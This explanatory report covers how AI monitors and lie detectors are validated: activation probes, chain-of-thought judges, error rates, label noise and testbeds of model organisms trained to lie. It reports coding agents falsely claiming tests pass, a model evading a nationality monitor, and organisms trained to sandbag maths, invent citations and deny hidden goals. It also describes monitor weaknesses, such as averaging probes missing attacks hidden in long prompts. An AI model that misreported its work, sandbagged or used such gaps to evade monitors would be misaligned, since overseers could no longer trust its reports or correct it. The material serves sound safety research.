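# Validating AI monitoring signals against the quantities they stand for

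## What a monitoring signal is and what validating it means

Organisations that run AI systems at scale use monitors. A monitor takes in a record of a system's activity, such as a user's request, the system's answer, the commands an agent ran or the numbers inside the model, and returns a score for each case. The operator may then use the score to block the request, send the transcript to a reviewer, or report the month's average in a safety report. The score usually stands in for a fact the operator can't observe directly, such as whether a language model lied or whether a request was part of an attack. Validating the score means finding out how closely it tracks that fact, and for which uses.

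Much of this validation has not been done. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of the 78 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated the monitoring in live production. The review covers all kinds of machine learning and found the evidence especially limited for generative AI, where much of it consists of vendors' claims.

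### Target and proxy

Suppose a company's coding agents (language models that write code and run commands) produce 100,000 transcripts in a month. Each transcript ends with a report to the user, and a tool log records every command and its result. In 500 transcripts, the log contradicts the report. For instance, an agent reports that all tests pass, but the log has no record of it running them. The company doesn't know how many such transcripts there are or which ones they are.

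The target quantity is what the company wants to know. For a single transcript, this is whether the report is false, and for the month, it is how often false reports occur. A proxy signal is a measurement the company uses in place of the target because it is cheaper, faster or the only one available. A ground-truth label is the best available determination of whether the report in one transcript is false, such as the verdict of an engineer who compared the report with the log. The label can still be wrong.

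*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied a problem much like the one in the example. Agents announced success when the system's state showed failure, such as an airline agent confirming a refund that the database had no record of. Advani counted 616 such cases among 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. That is about 6% of runs, roughly twelve times the rate in the invented company.

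Some proxies are the same kind of thing as their target. A company that wants to know how many false reports its transcripts contain can count them in a random sample of 1,000, and ordinary sampling theory bounds the error. Most monitoring signals are heterogeneous proxies, which can mean two things. The signal can differ in kind from its target. A rating of 7 out of 10, for example, is not a number of false reports, and only labelled cases can connect the two. The signal's relation to the target can also vary between types of case, so that a score of 0.8 goes with a false report most of the time in short sessions but hardly ever in long ones. One good set of labels would establish the relation if the signal differed only in kind, but where the relation varies, labels from one type of case may be worthless for another.

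### Signals from activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations, and an activation probe is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest version is the linear probe. For a text of n tokens, let xⱼ be the activation vector of token j at one chosen layer, w a vector of weights of the same length, and b a constant. Then

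z = b + (1/n) · Σⱼ (w · xⱼ)

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, averages these sums over the text, and uses the logistic function to convert the average to a score s between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and bias b so that scores on labelled cases come close to their labels, 1 or 0. The operator picks a threshold τ and raises an alarm whenever s exceeds it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used this form as a baseline for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Such probes are attractive because they need little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they use six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language-model monitors.

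Besides a plain average over tokens, McKenzie and colleagues tried pooling by the highest single token, the last token, averages with learned weights and the highest average over a moving window. The pooling method can decide whether a probe works at all. If fifty tokens of an attack each have a weighted sum of 10 and every other token has 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 500 tokens but about 0.0006 in a prompt of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues observed this kind of failure. At one fixed threshold, their averaging linear probe missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and 99.13% of attacks placed in very long ones. The relation between the probe's score and the presence of an attack varies with prompt length, which is a form of heterogeneity, so any single detection rate for this probe would mostly reflect the mix of short and long prompts in the test. Taking the maximum instead can produce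 many false alarms. One of their maximum-based probes missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected, which takes the highest weighted average over ten-token windows, missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a model's activations hold no information about a probe's target that the complete text lacks. Activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed, so an ideal reader of that text would do at least as well as the probe. A probe can still offer the same information in a form that a small classifier can use. The comparison with an ideal reader assumes that the reader has all the text the model processed, including any hidden instructions.

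### Signals from outputs

An output monitor works from what the model produces: its answers, actions, written reasoning or token probabilities. The most common type is a judge model, a language model that rates or classifies another model's output. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave a judge the whole transcript except the system prompt and asked it to rate its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10. They counted ratings of 8 and above as lies, a threshold they set by hand. A judge can also produce a finer-grained score. McKenzie and colleagues gave a model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes, and converted their relative likelihood into a number between 0 and 1.

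Output monitors differ in the material they receive. An action-only monitor gets the commands, tool calls and results. One of Advani's detectors used only the sequence of requests that coding agents sent to other software; false claims of success tended to follow long runs of requests that read data and changed nothing. A chain-of-thought monitor gets the reasoning that the model writes before it answers or acts. Whether this reasoning improves detection has to be tested. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) takes action-only monitoring as the baseline and treats the reasoning as worth the effort to preserve only where access to it materially improves detection. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) instead compares the best possible monitor that has the prompt and reasoning with the best possible one that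 has only the prompt. Written reasoning can also contain the same error as the model's final claim. In Advani's data, the model with the highest rate of false success, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, often argued in its reasoning that the action must have worked, without checking.

Chain-of-thought monitors also differ in their targets. Some evaluations in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) test whether a monitor can tell if an outside influence altered the response. Others test whether it can identify the steps the model used, or predict whether the final answer has a certain property without seeing that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) narrows the question of influence to whether a factor was among the key ones behind the answer, because no written reasoning could record every detail of the computation. A monitor's good performance on one of these targets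 does not establish anything about its performance on the others.

The last kind of output signal is the model's report on itself. The operator asks the model "Did you lie?" and records how much probability it assigns to each reply. The score is a difference of log-probabilities, ln p(yes) − ln p(no), and the logistic function turns it into p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)). *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-letter self-report with a prompt that attributed the same transcript to another AI. Models of every size detected lies better when given the second prompt. Cooney and colleagues tested an indirect version, in which a classifier uses the yes-or-no log-probabilities from fifty questions unrelated to the lie. The lie-detection probe in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) can combine activations with an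 output signal, an eight-number summary of the reply's log-probabilities.

### Error rates in the running example

Suppose that the company's monitor flags 1,000 of the month's transcripts, and that 300 of the flags are correct.

| | Report false | Report accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

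The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, here 300 of 500, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 700 of 99,500, or 0.70%. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, or 99.30%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the behaviour occurs, here 0.5%. The monitor's operating point is its threshold together with the true- and false-positive rates at that threshold.

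So the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in 142, and yet seven alarms in ten are false. The harmless transcripts outnumber the others by 199 to one, and a small share of a very large group is still a large number. With base rate π, true-positive rate T and false-positive rate F,

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If false reports made up 5% of transcripts, the same T and F would give a precision of 82%. On a test set with equal numbers of real and harmless cases, they would give 99%. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets, as many researchers do. This is a reasonable way to measure T and F, but precision on a balanced set does not show what share of an operator's review queue would be real cases. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% because most real traffic is harmless, and blocking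 even a modest share of harmless prompts can make a safeguard unusable. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the company would have to keep false alarms to 33 a month, a false-positive rate of about 0.03%.

Advani's data illustrate the same point. When a simple text classifier flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes with 50% precision. False successes made up about 7% of the cases in that comparison. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same at a base rate of 0.5%, precision would fall to about 6%.

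AUROC describes the score without any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The company's month contains 500 × 99,500 such pairs, or nearly 50 million. A score unrelated to the target would order half of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5.

### Five claims about a score

An operator who calls a monitor validated may be making any of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the score ranks cases, that the score is a probability, that the threshold produces the stated error rates, that the average score gives the base rate, or that a change in the score means a change in the target.

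Validating a monitor's ranking requires the least evidence, only labelled positive and negative cases that were not used in training. Hopkins and colleagues reported AUROC, which measures ranking, because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. Dividing every score by ten would also leave it unchanged. Some monitors rank cases poorly. None of the judges that Advani tested on the customer-service runs exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification in the prompt. Good ranking establishes little else about a monitor. For example, a monitor with 60% recall at a 0.70% false positive rate could arithmetically have any AUROC from 0.60 to 0.997.

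A probability claim concerns the score's numerical values, which have probability calibration if, for example, about 30% of transcripts scored around 0.3 are false reports. The logistic function guarantees a value between 0 and 1, but it does not guarantee calibration. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, but their calibration was imperfect, so the team selected uncertain cases by their distance from the median score instead of from 0.5. Conversely, a monitor that gave every transcript a score of 0.005 would be perfectly calibrated in the company's month but could not tell any two transcripts apart. Testing a probability claim requires labelled cases across the range of scores, in the same proportions as in use.

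People also call a monitor "calibrated" when its threshold keeps to the intended error rates, which *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) distinguishes from probability calibration. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure: scoring a calibration set of harmless prompts, setting the threshold so that a chosen share α of them scores above it, then counting how many fresh harmless prompts and how many attacks exceed it. With α at 5% and a calibration set of curated instructions, one detector on Llama-2 flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users. A probe that Gao tested on hijacked agents had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 real cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Part of that gap arises because the AUROC refers to single attempts and the false-alarm rate to groups of ten.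 Gao also labels the test as insufficiently supported, because it fell short of the 40 real cases required in advance. McKenzie and colleagues found a smaller gap without the difference in units, with their best probe catching 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false positives.

Cooney and colleagues tested one probe on models prompted to lie and then on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known behaviour. The probe kept some of its ability to rank, with median AUROC falling from 0.91 to 0.75, but its threshold barely beat chance on the model organisms. Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity at the threshold, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.50 is chance.

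The average of a monitor's flags can differ from the base rate, as it does here, where the company's monitor flags 1.0% of transcripts and the base rate is 0.5%. The flagged share equals πT + (1 − π)F, where π is the base rate, T is the share of transcripts with false reports that the monitor flags, and F is the share of other transcripts it flags. A month with no false reports would therefore still bring about 700 flags. The average can be used to estimate the base rate only when someone has measured T and F on labelled cases from the same population, or has shown that the scores are calibrated probabilities there.

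Claims about change are the most likely to be wrong because they assume that the monitor's error rates stay constant. Suppose flags fall from 1,000 to 800 the following month. If recall and the false-positive rate have not changed, false reports have dropped from 500 to about 163. But there may still be 500 false reports. The monitor could have caught 300 of them, as before, and raised 200 fewer false alarms because users brought easier tasks. Or false alarms could have stayed at 700 while recall fell to 20% because the agents now word their false reports differently. Only labels from the second month can distinguish these cases.

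## Defining the target quantity and obtaining ground-truth labels

Before anyone can label a transcript, the coding company has to decide what counts as a false report. Suppose an agent writes that all tests pass when it has run only 40 of the 60 tests, and those 40 passed. Or suppose all 60 passed, and the agent then changed the code again. Two careful engineers could label these transcripts differently. To settle such cases in advance, the company could write a rule that a report is false if it states a result that the log contradicts or that no command in the log could have produced. Under that rule the first report is false, but the rule needs another clause about the order of events to cover the second.

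Once the target is defined, how hard it is to label depends on where the evidence is. Logs are enough to label some targets. Others require human judgement or can only be known later. Some concern what the model believed or intended, which nobody can observe directly.

### From log entries to beliefs

Even a complete log needs interpretation. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) used a language model to label which actions of AI agents served a hidden side task, such as disabling a firewall. The agents were working on BashArena, a benchmark of system-administration and programming tasks. In 610 of the 628 tasks, an agent could reach a database server only after adding it to the firewall's whitelist, and some honest agents switched the firewall off while debugging and restored it later. Labelling such commands correctly required reading the instructions for the main task, which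 had a median length of 5,252 characters. Almost all the honest actions that the model wrongly assigned to the side task were firewall steps.

For targets such as whether a message is toxic or a request is harmful, people's judgements are usually the only labels available. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, note that these labels vary with the reviewer, the context and the wording of the instructions. Having several people label the same cases shows how consistent the labels are (their reliability), but not whether they capture the intended target (their validity), since reviewers who all misread the instructions in the same way can still agree.

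Other labels arrive late, as when the company learns weeks afterwards that code an agent called finished has failed in use.

The hardest targets are internal to the model. The company can establish from the log that 500 of its reports are false, but not whether the agents knew they were false. An agent may have misread some output or lost track of a failed command in a long session. Labels from the log are enough if the company only wants to keep false reports away from users, but not if it wants to know whether its agents conceal failures.

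Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses of lie detectors. As one auditing tool among several, a detector can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically, and labels of the model's behaviour are enough to test it. A stronger use would be to support claims such as "there is a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". Testing a detector for that use requires cases in which someone has established what the model believed.

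### How a label can miss its target

Guerdan and colleagues drew a causal diagram of the ways a label can differ from its target. They studied predictive models that inform human decisions about bail, medical care or child welfare. They excluded generative models, but most of the diagram's structure also applies to monitoring. They write Y* for the outcome that people care about and Y for the recorded label used in its place, which they call the proxy. For example, a hospital that wants to predict medical need (Y*) may have records only of the cost of care (Y). Monitoring adds another step, because the monitor's score stands in for the label, which stands in for the target.

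They describe the two links as two models:

Ŷ* = Fₘ(X, Z, D, Y)

Ŷ = Fₚ(X)

The measurement model Fₘ turns the available records into a working estimate, Ŷ*, of the target Y*. These records are the case's features X, any extra information Z that the developers have but the deployed system will lack, past decisions D and the label Y. The prediction model Fₚ then estimates Ŷ* from the features alone or, in some settings, from the features and a human decision. Ordinary tests on held-out data can evaluate Fₚ but not Fₘ, because nobody has recorded Y*. An AUROC of 0.99 on held-out labels therefore shows that a monitor predicts the labels, and any errors in those labels affect the score without being detected.

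One of the five sources of bias in the diagram is outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between Y and Y*. It would arise at the coding company if some agents ran their tests in a second shell that the log didn't cover, and engineers therefore marked true reports as false.

The other four sources arise because earlier decisions affect what happens or what gets recorded. Suppose the company's monitor sends suspicious transcripts back to the agent, which then corrects its report. The final report is true because the monitor intervened, so a new monitor trained on final reports would learn that such sessions are harmless. This is an intervention effect. If engineers read only flagged transcripts, the 200 false reports that the monitor missed never receive a label, which is the selective labels problem. If the monitor mostly flagged long sessions, those sessions are over-represented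 in the labelled cases, which is selection bias. Confounding occurs when information missing from the dataset influences both the decision and the outcome. For instance, a client with an unusually fragile codebase might ask the company by phone for closer supervision, and agents working on that codebase might also fail more often. Reweighting the labelled cases can correct for selection, but the usual methods assume there is no such confounding.

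Researchers seldom examine these biases. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on human decisions with algorithmic advice. In 66 of them, researchers treated the label as identical to the target, with no unrecorded information and no effect of decisions on outcomes.

Since no single test can validate a measurement model, they recommend combining several partial ones. When several labels relate to the same target, a developer can train on one and test on the others. The coding company could check whether a monitor trained on engineers' verdicts also predicts which code changes users later reverse. A sensitivity analysis estimates how much label error it would take to change a conclusion. A synthetic test introduces known errors into the data, although its result depends on the assumed pattern of errors. The check that takes the least effort is a thought experiment called the Oracle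 Test, in which the developer supposes that a model predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. A monitor that perfectly predicted contradictions between an agent's report and the log would still pass an agent that deleted the failing tests and truthfully reported that all remaining tests passed.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Labels are also hard to obtain for internal targets such as strategic deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They argue that the main obstacle to progress on detectors is the lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty.

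Misleading behaviour need not be strategic. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. Some language model behaviour is hard to classify as one or the other. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may have just acquired a habit of phrasing. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model could infer about its situation and see whether its behaviour changed too. A test set that mixes habits with plans can make a good detector of planned deception look inaccurate, because the detector might not respond to habits at all.

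Role-play creates a second ambiguity. Models trained to be honest assistants have rarely lied unprompted, so researchers put them in fictional scenes. In one scene from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent after a security incident, and the President asks whether the classified documents are still safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and included stage directions about its posture and voice. The answer is dishonest under MASK's rules, but the model may have been writing fiction, and writing a character who lies is not deception. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see such prompts in deployment. The larger and newer models rated most MASK prompts as unconvincing and prompts from real applications as much more plausible. This evidence is provisional, because asking the question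 could itself have caused the doubt.

Another dataset, Harm Pressure, doesn't give the model an explicit role but has a similar weakness. The user claims to be making a bioweapon, asks a multiple-choice question and requests a single letter in reply. The dataset counts a wrong letter as a lie if the model knows the answer. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation, so this behavior looks more like an attempt to refuse while following the requested format.

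The third problem is that a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, it continued to identify as Qwen under ordinary questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After MASK scenes, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify as Gemini again. So a researcher who labels "I am Qwen" as a lie because the model calls itself Gemini elsewhere may be mislabelling a sincere statement.

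All three problems come from inferring beliefs from behaviour. If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often infer what it believes. Animals' wants are fairly predictable, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so we have no other behaviour to compare them with.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each helpful but insufficient. One is to drop the requirement that the model intend to deceive, and look for statements it knows to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believes. For example, training a model to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may instead teach it that the phrase changes which answer is right.

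Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. A stated plan to deceive is usually unambiguous, but this method labels every unstated deception as honest. A test based on these labels therefore can't show whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words. The method would also become less useful if future models learned to plan without writing the plan down.

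A third option is to train a known belief into a model, for example by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents in which the belief is true. Researchers then have to verify that the training worked, which again requires determining what the model believes. The training often fails, especially when the belief is implausible. Verification is harder if the model is also trained to hide the belief, because asking it no longer works. Beliefs are easier to check when they affect more than what the model asserts. For example, a belief about the user's gender can change the advice the model gives.

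Studying agents in realistic settings lets researchers compare what the agents say with what they do. A coding agent that deletes a test and then reports success provides better evidence of deception than a chatbot in a fictional scene. However, behavior in realistic settings also has more possible innocent explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time did not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

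The last option is to train detectors on simple cases and hope they generalise to strategic deception. They may well, as simple methods often have in machine learning. But nobody could show this without labelled cases of such deception, and an operator would need that evidence before, say, halting a deployment because of a detector's alarm.

### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI build on the first workaround. Their target is the knowing falsehood, a statement that the model believes to be false. A transcript contains one if the model believes, given everything before its final reply, including its own reasoning, that at least one statement in that reply is false. The definition does not depend on intent or on whether the statement is actually false, so a true statement counts if the model believes it to be false. Misleading statements that the model believes to be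 true do not count, so an agent that reports only its successful tests, and describes them accurately, has told no knowing falsehood.

They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

- **Contextual evidence.** The context clearly supports the statement, for example because a tool has returned it as a result.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The model asserts the statement with high probability once the researcher removes a pressure or incentive to deny it, changing as little else as possible and leaving no competing incentive in place.
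- **Training.** The model performs well on training data that it could not have learned to predict without taking in the statement.

When contextual evidence establishes that a statement is false, the label depends only on the transcript, so it holds for any competent model that reads it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this to build FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 labelled transcripts. Many of the transcripts take a truthful or deceptive answer from an existing dataset and add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply that may be true or false. They use the term "introspective" for cases where labelling requires knowledge of the particular model. For example, a model that denies having a hidden goal is lying only if it has that goal.

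The criteria make labelling practical, but each relies on an assumption that Smith and colleagues question. Contextual evidence establishes what a model believes only if the model has taken that evidence in. If an agent overlooks a failed test on one line of a very long log and reports success, it has made a mistake, but its report would be labelled a lie under the criterion. The company could reduce this risk by counting only failures that the agent responded to, for example by rerunning the test.

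Neutral elicitation assumes that pressure changes what a model says but not what it believes. One of the FIBS evaluations used exam questions that a model answered the same way in ten out of ten neutral attempts, then added a hint, in the form of an answer key, that led it to switch. An answer key can pressure the model, but it can also persuade the model that the new answer is right. The evaluation partly avoids this problem by having the model say whether it would have given the same answer without the key. A "yes" is untrue even if the key persuaded the model, although the model may not know how it would otherwise have answered.

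It is hard to show that a model needed the belief to perform well in training, since a learned habit could produce the same outputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a model that promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but not to free users. One line of the system prompt gives the customer's tier. In validation, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers' questions about graphics processors (GPUs), and in none of 159 answers to free users. It denied having the goal in both settings. The two settings therefore give near-identical denials with opposite labels, which rules out many accidental differences in wording. The behaviour confirms that the goal is active in only one setting, but any belief the model has about that goal is still inferred.

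### Testing lie detectors against verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made the most detailed attempt to supply the missing labels. They first surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In several cases, the creators had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Many of the organisms also use Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about its own behaviour proved unreliable. Without any special training, it falsely reported having four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

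The institute's team built two testbeds. One of them, Varied Deception, consists of lies produced by prompts. The team took general-knowledge questions, removed those with wrong or ambiguous reference answers, and kept the ones that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then paired every question with one system prompt that encouraged honesty and one that induced lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. The evaluation set has about 5,000 samples and 64 prompts of each type. Cooney and colleagues regard this testbed mainly as a way to compare detectors, because role-play may change a model's belief.

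For the second testbed they trained 13 model organisms, using seven hidden behaviours and two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the 14 combinations did not lie consistently enough to use. Two of the behaviours involve a secret belief that the user is male or female. The others are:

- answering maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in other languages;
- inventing citations on AI safety;
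- steering users away from requests that could harm animals;
- giving uncritical praise to apparent employees of Anthropic, an AI company;
- presenting itself favourably in comparisons with other AI systems.

To train each organism, the team wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it, then collected its responses to about 2,000 questions. Another language model lightly edited the responses for consistency. The team then fine-tuned the base model on the edited responses without the system prompt, so it learned to behave as if the prompt were still there.

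The main evidence of belief is the models' written reasoning, and the team discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But the models had learned to write this reasoning, so it might not reflect what drives their answers. The team therefore also tested some of the organisms on unfamiliar tasks that drew on the belief indirectly. One task was to translate a first-person sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms followed their trained belief in 60% of such tests on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. An earlier organism from another group, trained to assume a male user, did so in 49%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. A model can often give an acceptable answer without using the belief, so perfect scores were unlikely.

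Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors. The chain-of-thought judge was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reasoning and the answer. The Apollo probe is a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first published in 2025. The institute's version corrects an error in how the original code set the threshold. The new Did-You-Lie probe reads activations at the point where the model answers yes or no when asked whether it lied. The last detector is the classifier based on unrelated yes-or-no questions.

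The team tested the detectors on prompted lying by 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. For the judge, part of the trend may reflect whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before answering, and at least 0.95 on many of the recent reasoning models.

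The three detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse on the model organisms, as their medians show:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lying | Balanced accuracy, trained lying | AUROC, prompted lying | AUROC, trained lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

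Two of the three detectors had almost no value at their chosen thresholds. The two probes had the same median AUROC on trained lying, which suggests that the Did-You-Lie probe's advantage in balanced accuracy comes more from its threshold than from better ranking.

To test whether training caused the decline, the team gave an unmodified Qwen 3.5 the system prompts for the gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed at about chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained organisms seems to come from the fine-tuning. Testing only prompted or only trained lies could not have separated these explanations.

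The results cover a narrow range of lying models. All 13 organisms come from two closely related base models and learned their behaviour by imitating responses to a prompt. Lying that emerges during ordinary training could look different inside the model. No one trained the organisms to evade the detectors, and doing so would probably have made detection harder.

### The circularity of verifying beliefs

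The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, well above the other detectors. But the team had built and selected the organisms using the same evidence that the judge reads. The system prompts behind the gender and maths organisms told the model to reason explicitly about its secret, and the filter then removed responses whose reasoning did not mention it, so lies that did not show in the reasoning had little chance of entering the testbed. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the judge. Its score is therefore evidence only about lies that a model spells out in its reasoning.

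This problem goes beyond one filter. To label a statement as a lie, someone must show that the model believed otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every verified testbed therefore contains only lies that some method can already detect. Cooney and colleagues add that lies one method can detect may also be easier for other methods to detect, so results could also be too favourable for detectors that don't read the reasoning. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

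Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the same organisms and selected their test cases in a similar way, keeping lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it did not. By construction, that monitor would be right on every one of these cases. The team removed the reasoning from the text before applying its probes, so the probes could not simply read the evidence behind the labels, but the lies were still ones that the reasoning had revealed.

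Their results also raise doubts about the organism that underperforms at maths. Their probes ranked most organisms' lies well, but the AUROC for this one was only 0.63, even though it showed the strongest evidence of belief in the institute's tests, the 94% on unfamiliar questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal at the moment when it denies it. When they put an example of the behaviour in the context, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their suggestion is compatible with the institute's result, because a model might reason about underperforming while it does maths and not connect this with a later question about itself. But a poor detector result is weak grounds for doubting a label. If researchers discard every label that conflicts with a detector's output, their validation can't reveal the detector's errors. The experiment with the added example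 is better evidence because it changes the model's situation and leaves the detector as it was, though the example could equally have created a belief that the model lacked before.

The practical remedy is to base labels on evidence that the monitor under test does not receive. To test a chain-of-thought judge, for example, researchers could identify lies from the model's behaviour in separate tasks, such as the French translations, regardless of what its reasoning contained. Cooney and colleagues list three types of evidence for a model's belief: the model's behaviour, its internals and how the belief was instilled. They consider none sufficient alone. They also advise checking that the belief persists across contexts, without changing it in the process. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably leaves its belief intact, but supplying part of the answer might change it.

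### The cost of wrong labels

When the target behaviour is rare, a low rate of label error can badly distort an evaluation. Suppose the coding company has a perfect monitor, which flags all 500 false reports and nothing else. Reviewers label all of the month's transcripts. They recognise every false report but wrongly mark 1% of the 99,500 honest transcripts, or 995, as false. The monitor has flagged only 500 of the 1,495 transcripts labelled false, so its apparent recall is 33%. The base rate estimated from the labels is 1.5%, three times the true figure.

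In general, if reviewers recognise every real case and wrongly mark a share e of the harmless ones, a perfect monitor has

apparent recall = π / (π + (1 − π)e)

where π is the base rate. The right-hand side is the precision of the labels themselves. At a base rate of 50%, the same 1% error would reduce apparent recall only to 99%. Errors in the other direction do much less damage here. If reviewers missed 1% of the real cases, they would miss five, and the perfect monitor's apparent precision would be 99%.

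The apparent performance of an imperfect monitor depends on whether its errors coincide with those of the reviewers. The company's actual monitor flags 300 false reports and 700 honest transcripts. If the 995 labelling errors fall at random among the honest transcripts, about seven of them will be among the flagged ones. Apparent recall then drops from 60% to 307/1,495, or 21%, while apparent precision barely changes, from 30% to 31%. Suppose instead that the same features mislead both the reviewers and the monitor, and that the 995 labelling errors include all 700 of the monitor's false alarms. Apparent precision then rises to 100% and apparent recall to 67%. Shared errors are a particular risk when one language model supplies the labels and a related model does the monitoring.

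Published audits suggest that label error rates of 1% or more are common. Cooney and colleagues used a model trained to answer without refusing to check WMDP, the set of questions about dangerous knowledge that Harm Pressure is based on. The model judged the reference answer wrong in 20% of questions, found several defensible answers in 8%, and found no correct answer in 2%. Manual spot checks indicated a similarly high rate. In the Harm Pressure transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model disputed 13% of the honest labels and 34% of the lying ones. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.77 on this data.

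Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate label noise in FIBS at 0.74% (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%) by comparing the labels with those assigned by another language model, Claude Fable 5, using a general definition of a contextual falsehood. The figure measures how often two fallible sources disagree, so it excludes errors they share and is inflated by the checking model's mistakes. The interval accounts only for sampling error. Noise at this level matters little in FIBS, where half the transcripts contain a falsehood, but if 0.74% of the company's honest transcripts were mislabeled, those 736 errors would outnumber the real false reports.

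Having a second reviewer reread the transcripts labeled positive removes most such errors with modest extra work. In the example, the second reviewer would reread 1,495 transcripts. If this reviewer also wrongly marks 1% of honest transcripts, independently of the first, about ten of the 995 errors remain, and the perfect monitor's apparent recall rises to 98%. Recall will not rise this much if both reviewers make the same mistakes for the same reasons, so the second should work without seeing the first verdict and, where possible, from different evidence.

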